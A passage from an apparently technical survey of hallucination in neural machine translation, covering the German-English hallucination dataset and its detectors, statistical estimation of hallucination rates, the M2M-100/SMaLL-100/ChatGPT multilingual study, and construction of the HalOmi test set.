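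Some of the scores compare the system's translation with a human one. Early trials showed that the human translation sometimes belonged to a different sentence, so a very bad score often had nothing to do with the system. The researchers therefore ran Bicleaner, which scores how likely two sentences are to be translations of each other, and dropped every held-out pair that scored below 0.5. This left about 1.3 million of the roughly 1.9 million pairs.

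They describe using this filter only on the held-out part, so "clean" refers only to the test sentences. Since the split was random, about 30% of the training pairs would presumably have failed the filter too. Not every pair that fails is mismatched, but the system probably learned from many bad pairs of the kind that Raunak and colleagues had shown to cause hallucinations.

In another respect the test was easy, because the held-out sentences came from the same collections as the training sentences. Users usually enter text that is less like a system's training data, so the hallucination rate in everyday use would probably have been higher.

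### Choosing 3,415 translations to read

The researchers scored all the translations with ten criteria that earlier work had used or suggested:

- three quality scores, of which COMET and chrF2 need a human translation to compare with and COMET-QE does not
- Seq-Logprob, and a measure of how much the translation differs from ten alternatives that the system generates with random parts of the network switched off
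- two measures of unusual attention
- a detector that other researchers had trained to spot individual hallucinated words
- two yes-or-no rules, one for repeated n-grams and one for English output that recurs for several different German sentences

The researchers took the 250 worst translations by each criterion, then drew another 250 at random from about the worst 0.4% of each ranking (some 5,000 translations). They used the worst-scored translations to find as many hallucinations as possible, and the random draws to see how a criterion behaves when its score is bad but not extreme. They chose 0.4% because earlier studies had reported hallucination rates of 0.2% to 2% on familiar text, and they expected a better system on cleaner text to be near the low end.

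Eight of the criteria give a graded score, so together they could supply up to 4,000 translations. The two rules flagged only 32 and 47. Many translations were on more than one list, and the final set had 3,415.

Professional translators then judged whether each translation was correct and, if not, answered yes-or-no questions about repetition, detachment, omissions and wrong names. On the 400 translations that two of them judged, their agreement was 0.62 on whether a translation was correct and 0.89 on whether it was fully detached. The distinction between correct and slightly wrong translations is therefore less reliable than the count of fully detached ones.

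| Judgment | Translations | Share of the 3,415 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,048 | 60.0% |
| Wrong, but not hallucinated | 1,073 | 31.4% |
| Fully detached hallucination | 118 | 3.5% |
| Strongly detached hallucination | 90 | 2.6% |
| Oscillatory hallucination | 86 | 2.5% |

A few translations were both strongly detached and oscillatory, and these counts include them only as oscillatory. Dale and colleagues, who reused the dataset, give 323 hallucinations and 1,044 other errors. Both sets of counts total 1,367 faulty translations, so they differ only in how 29 of them are classified.

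Most of the translations were fine, even though each had looked suspicious by at least one criterion. The 118 fully detached hallucinations consist of only 44 different English texts, because the system repeated stock sentences. It produced "The staff were very friendly and helpful" for the sentence about mobile phones and for one about opening the windows of a hotel room to enjoy the view. For a sentence about a van with a shower and enough space for two, it produced the same remark about the staff and another about the clean room.

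Raunak and colleagues found that their system copied wrong translations word for word from the training data. Guerreiro and colleagues found that only 4 of the 44 texts were exact copies of a training translation. The others contained long stretches that were frequent in the training data, so they probably come from there too, but in pieces. The difference is not surprising, because Raunak and colleagues had put each of their wrong translations into the training data a thousand times.

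### Which criteria found the hallucinations

COMET found the most hallucinations, but it needs a human translation for comparison, which people who rely on machine translation usually don't have. Seq-Logprob was the best of the criteria that work without one, and did about as well as COMET. This was unexpected, because the model already computes Seq-Logprob when it translates, while several of the other criteria were designed specifically to find hallucinations.

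COMET-QE was among the worst methods at detecting hallucinations. Most of the translations it flagged were wrong, but few were hallucinated, and it missed almost all the fully detached hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues attribute this to quality estimators being trained mostly on decent translations, which leaves them poorly prepared to distinguish bad translations from absurd ones. To avoid false alarms, some earlier work had counted a translation as hallucinated only if it also had a very low quality score. Filtering Seq-Logprob's results this way with COMET-QE would have discarded nearly 80% of the hallucinations that Seq-Logprob had found.

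All 32 translations that the repeated n-gram rule flagged were oscillatory hallucinations. It missed the other 54, partly because it searches for repeated runs of four tokens and many oscillations are milder than that. For example, one translation in the dataset ends "unmistakable in design and design", which repeats a single word.

Only 10 of the 47 translations that the rule for recurring output flagged were hallucinations. It caught only 7 of the 118 fully detached hallucinations, although it was meant to catch exactly this kind. Those 118 translations contain just 44 different English texts, so at least 75 of them have the same text as another. The rule probably missed most of them because it also requires a translation's quality score to be in the lowest 1%.

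Bérard and colleagues had noticed that attention concentrates on the end-of-sentence marker when a system hallucinates, but in this search nearly all the translations with the most attention on that marker were correct. A related measure, the share of source words that receive hardly any attention, did much better, but it found few hallucinations that Seq-Logprob had missed. The detector trained on individual words flagged mostly correct translations. Its training examples were good translations with a few words replaced, which look nothing like a hallucinated sentence about hotel staff.

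In work on unfamiliar domains, Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, counted a translation as hallucinated if its chrF2 score against the human translation was below 0.01, where 1 is a perfect match. This threshold flagged only 2 of the 1.3 million translations, probably because chrF2 counts shared runs of one to six characters, and two English sentences of normal length have many letters in common whatever they are about. The Stockholm translation also shares the whole word "Stockholm" with the correct one. Relying on this threshold would give a rate of about one hallucination in 650,000 sentences, although the same output contained at least 294 hallucinations.

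The dataset soon became a standard test for new detectors. In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) reported detectors' results by hallucination type. The percentages below show how often a detector ranks a random hallucination of each type as more suspicious than a random other translation, so 50% is chance. CometKiwi is a successor to COMET-QE whose training data included some hallucinations.

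| Detector | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 96% | 80% | 71% |
| LaBSE | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| CometKiwi | 88% | 82% | 93% |

Seq-Logprob is weakest on oscillation, probably because a phrase becomes easy to predict once the system starts repeating it. Since detectors have different weak points, combining them helps. Himmi, Staerman and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation*, put the scores from several detectors on a common scale and added them. The combined score ranked 94% of such pairs correctly across all hallucination types, against 92% for LaBSE and 83% for Seq-Logprob alone.

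These figures hold for the 3,415 selected translations and would be different for ordinary output. Judging by the precision that Dale and colleagues report, Seq-Logprob has to flag around 2,100 of the 3,415 to catch 90% of the hallucinations in the set, and LaBSE around 1,100. These counts are high, but the correct translations in the set are there because some criterion had scored them badly, which makes them harder to tell from hallucinations than typical correct translations.

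The selection also makes it hard to compare Seq-Logprob, which was used to choose the set, with LaBSE, which was not. The set contains many good translations that Seq-Logprob wrongly flagged but few of LaBSE's worst false alarms, which makes LaBSE look better than it is. But the set also contains no hallucinations that only LaBSE would have found, which makes it look worse. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

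### Repairing flagged translations

Guerreiro and colleagues also proposed a repair method, DeHallucinator. When Seq-Logprob flags a translation, the system produces ten new versions with random parts of the network switched off and keeps the one that COMET-QE scores highest. On 200 flagged translations from the dataset, the share of correct ones rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell by about two thirds. Almost all the translations that were already correct stayed correct, and the fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to fix. COMET-QE had done badly as a detector, but picking the best of ten versions is closer to what it was trained for than recognizing the worst of a million. Dale and colleagues repeated the repair step on a different 200 sentences and got a smaller improvement. Correct translations rose from 20% to 54%, and hallucinations fell from 53% to 22%,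 or to 16% when LaBSE was used to choose. Their sample started with more hallucinations, and they counted a translation as hallucinated when their three annotators could not agree, so 85% is probably optimistic for hard cases. The method adds only a few percent to the work of translating, because only 0.4% of the sentences need ten new versions.

### Why 9% is not the hallucination rate

People read 3,415 translations and found 294 hallucinations, or 9%, but those translations had been selected. If the true rate were 294 in 1.3 million, a random sample of the same size would contain 0.8 hallucinations on average. Raising the share by selection is usually called enrichment.

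The 294 hallucinations found in the 1.3 million translations imply a rate of at least 0.023%, or about one in 4,400. The study gives no upper bound. Its published counts don't rule out a true rate of 0.2%, the low end of the earlier range, which would mean 2,600 hallucinations.

A smaller example shows how much one can learn about the whole from a selected sample. Suppose a system produces 100,000 translations, 20 of them hallucinated, and a detector places 15 of those 20 among the 400 translations it rates worst. A bilingual reader has time to read only 100.

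A reader who checks 100 translations drawn at random from all 100,000, which contain 20 hallucinations, can expect to find 100 × 20 / 100,000 = 0.02 hallucinations. If she draws them instead from the 400 that the detector ranked worst, which contain 15 hallucinations, she can expect to find 100 × 15 / 400 = 3.75, almost 190 times as many.

Now suppose that she finds 4. She knows how she chose the translations, so she can undo the effect of the selection. Each translation in the worst 400 had a 100 in 400 chance of being read, so each hallucination she found stands for four, and her estimate for the worst 400 is 16. This is inverse-probability weighting. In general, if $s$ is the set of translations that somebody read, $h_i$ is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that translation $i$ would be chosen for reading, then the estimated number of hallucinations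 is

$$\hat{H} = \sum_{i \in s} \frac{h_i}{\pi_i}$$

The estimate is right on average. A hallucination with $\pi_i = 1/4$ enters the sum a quarter of the time and counts as 4 when it does, so its average contribution is 1. In the example, the average result is 3.75 × 4 = 15, the true number of hallucinations in the worst 400. A single estimate, though, typically misses by six or seven in either direction, because the reader might find two cases or six, which would give estimates of 8 or 24.

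The five hallucinations outside the worst 400 have no chance of being chosen, so they never enter the sum, and no weight can correct for that. If there were 500 of them instead of five, the reader would see the same 100 translations and arrive at the same estimate. Reading all 400 would remove the random error and give exactly 15, but she would still know nothing about the translations outside the 400.

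The German-English study has both problems. The researchers read all of each criterion's worst 250 translations, so each of these has a weight of 1. A translation further down a ranking had about one chance in twenty of being read (250 out of 5,000), so a hallucination found this way represents about twenty. The count of 294 gives every case a weight of 1. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 294 were included only through a random draw from a single ranking. They would represent about 200 hallucinations, and the total would rise from 294 to 484, or 0.037%. The floor of 0.023% is therefore likely to be too low even for the part of the output that the detectors flagged as suspicious.

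### Hallucinations that no detector ranks as suspicious

Ten criteria miss fewer failures than one. For instance, the system sometimes copied the German sentence instead of translating it. The detector from Guerreiro and colleagues' optimal-transport study compares a translation's attention with that of good translations, and it misses these copies because their attention looks normal. The copies are still in the dataset, so another criterion must have caught them.

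Most of the hallucinations were flagged by several criteria at once, while most other errors were flagged by only one. The selection favored translations flagged by several criteria. With one chance in twenty per ranking, a translation in the tail of three rankings had about a 14% chance of being drawn, against 5% for a translation in the tail of one. The contrast with other errors is probably real, since those went through the same selection. But the overlap does not show how many hallucinations the criteria missed, because a translation that none of the ten flagged could not be in the dataset.

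Dale and colleagues plotted the Seq-Logprob scores of the strongly detached hallucinations and found two clusters. One was close to the scores of fully detached hallucinations, and the other was close to those of minor errors, which scored nearly the same as correct translations. LaBSE separates the types better, but it wasn't among the ten criteria. Strongly detached hallucinations with unremarkable scores may well be more common in the unread output than in the dataset. The two translators also agreed least on strongly detached hallucinations.

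The only way to learn about the rest is to read a random sample of it. Dale and colleagues included a random sample when they built HalOmi, mainly so that the set would contain ordinary translations too. Counting what the detectors miss this way takes a lot of reading. Suppose the reader in the example then reads 1,000 random translations from the 99,600 outside the detector's worst 400. She has a 95% chance of finding none of the five hallucinations there. If she finds none, her upper bound of $3/n$ is 0.3%, which allows for up to 300 hallucinations. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, she would have to read about 45,000 translations.

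## Hallucination rates in M2M-100 and ChatGPT across more than 100 translation directions

The German-English search covered one small system and one direction, while *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro et al., 2023) covers much larger systems in more than 100 directions. The study produced over a million translations, too many for people to read, so the researchers used automatic detectors. The hallucination rates therefore depend on the detection cutoffs they chose, which matter most for the very low rates on high-resource pairs.

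### Models and test texts

The researchers tested M2M-100 in three sizes, with 418 million, 1.2 billion and 12 billion parameters. Even the smallest has more than five times as many parameters as the system in the German-English search. They also tested SMaLL-100, a 330-million-parameter model distilled from the largest M2M-100. The fifth system was ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), which they prompted in March 2023 without any example translations.

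Most of the test sentences came from FLORES-101, which has 2,009 sentences per direction. The researchers also used test sets from the WMT competitions and 2,100 sentences per direction from TICO, a collection of texts about COVID-19.

The study paired 32 languages with English, giving 64 directions, and added 25 directions without English that people need in practice, such as Greek to Turkish. For the medical text, it used 18 directions into and out of English. A pair without English counts as low-resource if either language is low-resource.

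### Sentences with small alterations

The perturbation test used translations from English into 31 languages. The researchers altered each English sentence in the same three ways as Xu and colleagues: misspellings, changed capitalization, and a common token or punctuation mark added at the beginning. They changed characters with a probability of 1%, compared with 10% in the earlier study.

Two thresholds on spBLEU determined what counted as a hallucination. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits text into word pieces so that it works for many languages, and its scores run from 0 to 100.

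1. Keep a sentence only if all five systems score above 9 on the unaltered version. Then rank the remaining sentences by their average score across the systems and take the best 20%.
2. Translate the altered versions, and count a hallucination if the score falls below 3.

Using the same sentences for all five systems makes the comparison fair. But these were the sentences the systems already translated best, so the test may understate how fragile the systems are on harder ones. Tamil had too few acceptable translations to be included.

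The study gives average rates, which correspond to very few hallucinations. If the best 20% means 402 of the 2,009 sentences, altering each in three ways gives 1,206 sentences per language, and every published rate corresponds to a whole number of hallucinations. The table shows these implied counts in brackets.

| Model | Low-resource (7 languages) | Medium-resource (19 languages) | High-resource (5 languages) |
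|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, 418M | 0.261% (22) | 0.140% (32) | 0% (0) |
| M2M-100, 1.2B | 0.083% (7) | 0.035% (8) | 0% (0) |
| M2M-100, 12B | 0.296% (25) | 0.017% (4) | 0% (0) |
| SMaLL-100 | 0.213% (18) | 0.009% (2) | 0.017% (1) |
| ChatGPT | 0.059% (5) | 0.183% (42) | 0% (0) |

The five systems together produced one hallucination in the high-resource languages. Each system translated about 6,000 altered sentences into these languages, so a system with no hallucinations in the test could still have a true rate of about 0.05%. The rates are well below the 0.5% to 2.6% that Xu and colleagues found for English-Chinese, probably in part because the misspellings were lighter and the sentences were chosen to be easy.

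Larger models did not consistently hallucinate less. In the low-resource languages, the 12-billion-parameter model produced 25 hallucinations and the 1.2-billion-parameter model produced 7. The cases were concentrated in a few languages. For example, SMaLL-100's 18 low-resource cases came from two languages. In Asturian, a Romance language of northern Spain, the largest model and SMaLL-100 had much higher rates than the smallest M2M-100.

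Guerreiro and colleagues also asked whether a sentence is safer if the system translated the unaltered version well. They found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.05 between the original score and hallucination, and concluded that the two are unrelated. The numbers don't really support this. When one outcome in a thousand is a hallucination, the correlation has to be tiny even if the relationship is strong. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, the correlation is

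$$r = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average original scores of the sentences that did and did not lead to hallucinations, and $s$ is the standard deviation of all the scores. With $p = 0.001$, the square root is about 0.03. A correlation of −0.03 then means that the sentences that led to hallucinations had original scores about one standard deviation below the rest, which is a sizeable gap. Part of it may be a difference between languages and not between sentences, since the researchers pooled all the language pairs.

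### How ChatGPT failed

ChatGPT had fewer hallucinations in low-resource languages than any other system, but more in medium-resource languages than in low-resource ones. Its failures also differed from those of the other systems, and many were in the wrong language, continued past the translation, or did not attempt one. When asked to translate a sentence about the history of Luxembourg into Vietnamese, it replied in Vietnamese that this was an English sentence and could not be translated. None of its failures in this test were oscillatory, whereas the dedicated systems often repeated characters.

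In another case, the English sentence was about sharks and contained the misspellings "humams" and "Mosb". ChatGPT answered in Lithuanian that this phrase needed translating, then quoted the English with both misspellings corrected. It had evidently recognized the altered words but failed to carry out the task. Fewer of the published examples are hallucinations detached from the source in the ordinary sense. In one, a sentence about Italian and Latin became a Croatian sentence about mysterious figures behind the Spartacist Alliance.

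The vast majority of these failures disappeared when the researchers sampled another translation, which makes it harder to attribute them to the alterations. The M2M models used beam search, which gives the same output each time, but ChatGPT ran with its default settings, which choose tokens partly at random. The researchers had tried the least random setting, but it caused server errors, especially for low-resource languages. The test includes only sentences that ChatGPT translated acceptably the first time, and a second attempt might occasionally have failed even without an alteration. Translating the unaltered sentences again would have shown how often this happens, but the researchers report no such control.

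The two-threshold rule can also catch bad translations that are not detached from their source. Guerreiro and colleagues checked for this and found that their detectors for natural hallucinations would have flagged more than 85% of the cases. Most of the rest were severe mistranslations, copies of the source, or output in the wrong language.

### Detecting hallucinations without readers

The researchers used one detector for each main kind of hallucination when testing unaltered sentences. They detected oscillation with the usual repeated n-gram rule but ignored flagged translations that scored above 9 spBLEU.

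The study tested for detachment by using ALTI+, a version of the ALTI score, to look for translations to which the source contributed unusually little. ALTI+ requires access to a model's internals, which OpenAI doesn't provide for ChatGPT, so this analysis covers only M2M-100 and SMaLL-100.

To define "unusually little", the researchers set a cutoff for each model using its translations of WMT test sets in high-resource pairs, where they expected it to do well. The lowest 0.02% of those translations' scores fell below the cutoff. They chose 0.02% because it matched hallucination rates in earlier work. To reduce false alarms, they dropped any flagged translation whose LaBSE or CometKiwi score was high enough to rank in the top 10% of the WMT translations.

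The high-resource results therefore depend partly on how the cutoff was set. If FLORES translations had the same spread of scores as the WMT ones, the cutoff would flag 0.02% of them, or four in 20,000, however many were really hallucinated. The study omits high-resource rates on WMT for this reason, but its FLORES rates for those languages use the same cutoff. The cutoff is more useful for comparing languages. If 11% of a model's low-resource translations score below it, that is more than 500 times the rate on the text used to set it.

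The detectors also miss cases. In the German-English dataset, the repeated n-gram rule raised no false alarms but missed most oscillatory hallucinations, so the oscillatory cases counted here are probably real, but the counts are probably too low.

### Rates by resource level

In the paper's first version, the average hallucination rates for the 64 directions into and out of English were as follows, with medians in brackets.

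| Model | Low-resource (16 directions) | Medium-resource (38 directions) | High-resource (10 directions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, 418M | 15.20% (2.86%) | 0.254% (0.05%) | 0.025% (0%) |
| M2M-100, 1.2B | 12.53% (1.42%) | 0.110% (0%) | 0.010% (0%) |
| M2M-100, 12B | 11.22% (2.19%) | 0.034% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| SMaLL-100 | 2.35% (0.57%) | 0.055% (0.02%) | 0.005% (0%) |

The high-resource figures cover German, Spanish, French, Portuguese and Russian. There are 20,090 translations across the ten directions, so 0.025% is five hallucinations, 0.010% is two and 0.005% is one. The largest model had none, but its true rate could still be 0.015% or slightly more.

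The high-resource counts are too small to give much evidence about which model is best. If the smallest and largest M2M-100 models had the same true hallucination rate, five hallucinations would all come from the same model about 6% of the time. The medium-resource counts are larger, and there the largest model clearly does better than the smallest, with 26 hallucinations (0.034%) compared with 194 (0.254%) in about 76,000 translations each.

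In low-resource directions, the averages are far above the medians because a few directions are much worse than the others. For each M2M-100 model, the worst eight of the 16 directions must account for at least 90% of the hallucinations, given the mean and the median. Slator's *Machine Translation Hallucination*, a trade-press summary of the study, lists directions where rates exceeded 10%:

- Azerbaijani and Welsh, both into and out of English
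- English to Pashto
- English to Asturian
- Tamil to English

The 12-billion-parameter model was below 10% in at least one direction on this list. It averaged 1.0% over the four Pashto and Swahili directions, so its rate from English to Pashto was at most about 4%. An average of 11% doesn't describe a typical low-resource language, because some, such as Croatian, get good translations despite their classification, while others fail very often.

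Results on the WMT test sets followed a similar pattern. Hausa was the only low-resource language, and the smallest M2M-100 model hallucinated on 48% of sentences translated into or out of it, compared with 28% for the middle model and 9% for the largest. In the medium-resource directions, average hallucination rates ranged from 0.12% to 0.45%.

In the 25 directions without English, the M2M-100 models' hallucination rates on low-resource pairs averaged 12.6%, 12.2% and 6.6%, in order of size. Most of the 1.2-billion-parameter model's 12.2% average came from Romanian to Armenian and Afrikaans to Zulu, where it hallucinated on nearly half of its translations. The researchers advise against comparing these averages with those for directions that include English, because the two sets cover different languages.

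Only two of the 25 directions were high-resource, Italian to French and Italian to German. In the 4,018 translations for these directions, the smallest M2M-100 model produced three hallucinations, SMaLL-100 one and the two larger models none.

### Translating into and out of English

Hallucinations were more frequent when the systems translated out of English than into it:

| Model | Into English | Out of English |
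|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, 418M | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| M2M-100, 1.2B | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| M2M-100, 12B | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| SMaLL-100 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The 2.5%, which follows from the model's overall average and its rate out of English, qualifies the study's conclusion that larger models in the same family hallucinate less. The hallucination rate halved from the smallest model to the largest when translating out of English, but rose when translating into English. Azerbaijani may be one reason for the rise. The largest model scored 9.5 spBLEU from Azerbaijani to English, barely above the middle model's 9.2, while the much smaller SMaLL-100 scored 15.4.

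Part of the difference between the two columns may also come from the detector. Guerreiro and colleagues found that the source contributed less to translations out of English for all language pairs, including those with good translations. Since they used the same cutoff in both directions, translations out of English started closer to it. They take the lower contribution as a sign that models detach more from the source in that direction. They may be right, but the measurement can't distinguish a greater tendency to hallucinate from a generally lower score.

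### Repetition, detachment and toxic text

In medium- and high-resource pairs, most hallucinations were oscillatory, and nearly all were when the target language was English. A typical English-to-German translation began with a statement that natural factors can interact, then repeated "miteinander" ("with one another") until the end of the sentence.

Detached hallucinations made up a larger share of hallucinations in low-resource pairs. A Welsh sentence about tourists choosing which landmarks to visit became an English one about sets of prime numbers. In Azerbaijani, a sentence about Christianity binding European states together became a repetitive one about the Prophet Muhammad.

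Detachment also occurred in high-resource pairs. One M2M-100 model translated a German headline meaning "Under tight security - the Tory party conference" as "Toughened Laminated Safety Glass - manufacturer, factory". The output reads like the title of a product page and probably comes from web text in the training data.

Some hallucinations contained insults or obscenities. The researchers searched for them using word lists from NLLB Team and colleagues, and found them almost only in translations from English into low-resource languages. In Tamil, more than one hallucination in eight contained such words. Different models produced the same toxic sentences for several unrelated sources, and larger models did not necessarily produce fewer.

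This repetition suggested that the sentences came from the training data, and the researchers found exact matches among the translations in the Common Crawl data used to build the training set. Bérard and colleagues had similarly traced their Reddit hallucinations to a web collection. Toxic hallucinations are therefore partly a data-cleaning problem, and more parameters may make a model more likely to memorize the bad pairs.

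SMaLL-100 produced copies of toxic sentences from its teacher, M2M-100. Guerreiro and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation passes on hallucinations, as Raunak and colleagues had found with noisy models. But SMaLL-100 was also trained on part of M2M-100's original training data, so it could have learned some of these sentences from that data.

### Why SMaLL-100 hallucinated less

SMaLL-100 has the fewest parameters of the four dedicated systems, yet its average hallucination rate in low-resource directions was about a fifth of the largest model's. Guerreiro and colleagues offer several explanations, all based on how SMaLL-100 differs from M2M-100.

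SMaLL-100 differs from M2M-100 in both training data and architecture. It was trained on 456 million sentence pairs, with about 100,000 for each direction, so languages with a lot of text did not dominate. Both models have a 12-layer encoder, but SMaLL-100 has a 3-layer decoder, while M2M-100's has 12 layers. A weaker decoder is presumably less able to produce fluent text by itself and has to rely more on the encoded source. SMaLL-100 also receives the target language code in the encoder instead of at the start of the output.

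The ALTI+ scores fit this explanation. The source contributed more to SMaLL-100's translations than to M2M-100's, and its contribution stayed about the same across resource levels. Because each model had its own cutoff, SMaLL-100's low rate is not just a result of its higher scores. But its developers changed the data, decoder and language code together, and nobody tested the changes separately, so the study cannot show which one matters.

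Fewer hallucinations did not always mean better translations. From English to Welsh, SMaLL-100 scored 46 on COMET-22, a quality score that compares a translation with a human one, while the largest M2M-100 scored 71. For the M2M-100 models, low-resource directions with better COMET-22 scores had clearly fewer hallucinations (correlations of −0.80 to −0.85). For SMaLL-100, the correlation was only −0.39. Some of its bad translations are evidently still based on the source text.

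Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, later used different detectors to retest SMaLL-100 and the smallest M2M-100 on the same 25 directions without English. They used about half of the FLORES sentences and counted translations with a chrF2 score below 10 out of 100, which means the output had very little in common with the human translation.

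| Measure, averaged over the 25 directions | M2M-100, 418M | SMaLL-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors of Guerreiro and colleagues | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| chrF2 below 10 | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Repeated n-gram rule alone | 2.4% | 0.7% |

SMaLL-100 does better on all three measures, but its advantage ranges from a factor of about 1.6 to nearly 6. None of the measures is clearly the right one. Output in the wrong language can also get a low chrF2 score, and a fluent translation unrelated to the source can easily score above 10. SMaLL-100 probably hallucinates less, but how much less is uncertain.

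Sennrich and colleagues also tested English with German and French in both directions. For both models, 0.0% of translations had a chrF2 score below 10, and the repetition rule flagged 0.0%. These results agree with the near-zero rates in the larger study and don't rely on its ALTI+ cutoff. However, the test covered only 4,048 translations per model, so it could have missed a rate of about 0.05%.

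Their paper also corrects the chrF2 threshold that Müller and Sennrich had published for counting hallucinations, which was misprinted as 0.01 instead of 0.10. The German-English search used the misprinted value when it found that the threshold flagged only 2 of 1.3 million translations.

### Medical text

Earlier studies had found that systems trained on medical text hallucinated on about a third of sentences from other fields. Guerreiro and colleagues suspected that specialized text might also make M2M-100 hallucinate, so they compared its results on TICO and FLORES in the same 18 directions. The table leaves out the medium-resource languages.

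| Model | Low-resource, FLORES | Low-resource, TICO | High-resource, FLORES | High-resource, TICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, 418M | 7.78% | 6.26% | 0.017% | 0.024% |
| M2M-100, 1.2B | 3.48% | 2.17% | 0.008% | 0% |
| M2M-100, 12B | 1.01% | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| SMaLL-100 | 0.45% | 0.43% | 0.008% | 0% |

The medical text slightly lowered the hallucination rates of all four models in the low-resource directions (Pashto and Swahili). The high-resource directions had too few hallucinations to show a difference either way, since 0.017% and 0.024% are two and three hallucinations in about 12,000 translations each.

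The researchers suggest that hardly any text falls outside M2M-100's training domains, because its huge training set came from all over the web. The earlier systems were trained on only one kind of text. This explanation is plausible, and it means the results don't conflict. Müller and colleagues tested a medical system on text from other domains, while this experiment tested a general system whose training data presumably included plenty of medical text.

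The result also concerns subject matter more than style, because TICO consists largely of edited text, such as scientific articles and public health announcements, and is about as clean as FLORES. Results may differ on noisy text. In one of the study's examples, the writer of an informal Ukrainian sentence can't say exactly because they don't know the city well yet. An M2M-100 model translated it as "I don't know" a dozen times. A single case doesn't establish that informal text causes more hallucinations, and tests on FLORES and TICO wouldn't detect such an effect.

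### Which failures can be repaired

Sennrich and colleagues found a way to prevent many hallucinations without a second model. A detached translation has little to do with its source, so it should be about as probable for any other source. Their method, source-contrastive decoding, therefore looks for a translation $Y$ that is probable given the true source $X$ but improbable given a random other sentence $X'$. It minimizes

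$$s(Y,X) = \sum_{i=1}^{|Y|} -\log\big(p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X) - \lambda\, p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X')\big)$$

They set $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty, to 0.7. Suppose the next word could be the start of a stock phrase, with a probability of 0.5 given either source, or a correct word, with a probability of 0.3 given the true source and 0.02 given the other. Ordinary decoding favors the stock phrase. With the penalty, the stock phrase scores 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the correct word scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.02 ≈ 0.29, so decoding favors the correct word.

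The method alone increased the number of translations that the smallest M2M-100 model mistakenly produced in English from 260 to 375 out of 57,684. The researchers reduced this to 88 by adding a similar penalty for words that would be probable if the target language were English or the source language.

With both penalties, the share of oscillatory translations across 57 mostly low-resource directions fell from 9.3% to 0.7% for the smallest M2M-100 and from 5.9% to 1.5% for SMaLL-100. The share with chrF2 below 10 fell from 7.3% to 1.2% for M2M-100 and from 5.6% to 1.8% for SMaLL-100. Translations between English and German or French, which already had no detectable hallucinations, became slightly worse. The penalties are therefore most useful where failures are common, and developers might switch them off for high-resource pairs.

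Guerreiro and colleagues tried to correct hallucinations by passing the source text to another model. This fallback only helps when a detector has flagged the hallucination. They first used models from the same family as fallbacks for each other and counted how many hallucinations each one corrected.

M2M-100 models corrected oscillatory hallucinations more often than detached ones. The researchers connect this to the shared training data, reasoning that if a detached translation comes from bad sentence pairs, another model trained on those pairs is likely to fail too. A bigger model of the same kind was therefore not a reliable backup. The largest M2M-100 had particular trouble correcting the detached hallucinations of SMaLL-100, its own distilled version.

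By contrast, SMaLL-100 corrected detached hallucinations more often than oscillatory ones when used as a fallback. Its different design and more evenly spread training data may have made it a better complement to M2M-100 than another M2M-100 model, even a larger one.

The researchers also tested two fallback models from outside the M2M-100 family: ChatGPT and a version of NLLB-200 with 3.3 billion parameters. Both almost eliminated oscillation, and ChatGPT produced very few repetitions or none. For pairs with English, both also translated low-resource languages better than any M2M-100 fallback. NLLB-200 generally did better than ChatGPT in low- and medium-resource languages. In directions without English, ChatGPT often failed to improve on the other fallbacks, especially in low- and medium-resource pairs, which the researchers attribute to its mostly English training data.

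## How the HalOmi test set was built from noisy comments and suspicious translations

The M2M-100 study used clean text and automatic detectors, so it did not show how systems handle informal text or whether human readers would agree with the detectors. HalOmi, a test set that Dale and colleagues at Meta AI released in 2023, addresses both questions on a much smaller scale. It contains 2,865 translations in 18 language directions, and about a third of the source texts are comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Professional translators marked the hallucinated words in each translation and the source words missing from it.

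HalOmi is mainly meant to test hallucination detectors, which requires many hallucinations. To get them, the researchers translated noisy text with a small model and favored suspicious translations when selecting examples. They applied this method unevenly across translation directions, which matters because they also used the dataset to compare directions.

### Languages, model and settings

Ten of the directions are high-resource: Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish, each into and out of English. Six are low-resource and pair English with Kashmiri and Manipuri, both spoken mainly in India, and Yoruba, spoken mainly in Nigeria. The last two directions are Spanish to Yoruba and back, which the model had to translate using training data that paired each language with English but not with the other.

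All the translations come from one system, the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200. The researchers chose it because it was the most popular model in the family and, as the smallest, potentially hallucinated the most. They note that nobody has checked whether findings from this model apply to other models.

The decoder kept five partial translations at each step and could not produce the same run of four tokens twice. The researchers also limited each translation to three times the source length plus five tokens. The ban on repetition stops most loops after a few words, so it probably removed most oscillatory hallucinations, which made up most of the hallucinations in medium- and high-resource pairs in the M2M-100 study. HalOmi is therefore mainly informative about detached hallucinations. Himmi and colleagues note that HalOmi has a much larger proportion of fluent, detached hallucinations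 than the German-English dataset, and no separate category for oscillation.

### Clean sentences and Wikipedia comments

The clean sentences come from the development set of FLORES-200, which extends FLORES-101 to about 200 languages. Dale and colleagues expected the model to rarely hallucinate on such text in high-resource languages, so they added noisier text from outside its usual domain.

HalOmi's English, Russian and Spanish comments came from a 2020 competition on detecting toxic comments, organized by Jigsaw, a Google unit. Its Arabic, Chinese and German comments came directly from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The two collections are similar because the Jigsaw comments also came from those pages. Editors there indent replies with colons and sign with a name and a timestamp, so when software splits a page into sentences, some of the pieces contain little besides formatting.

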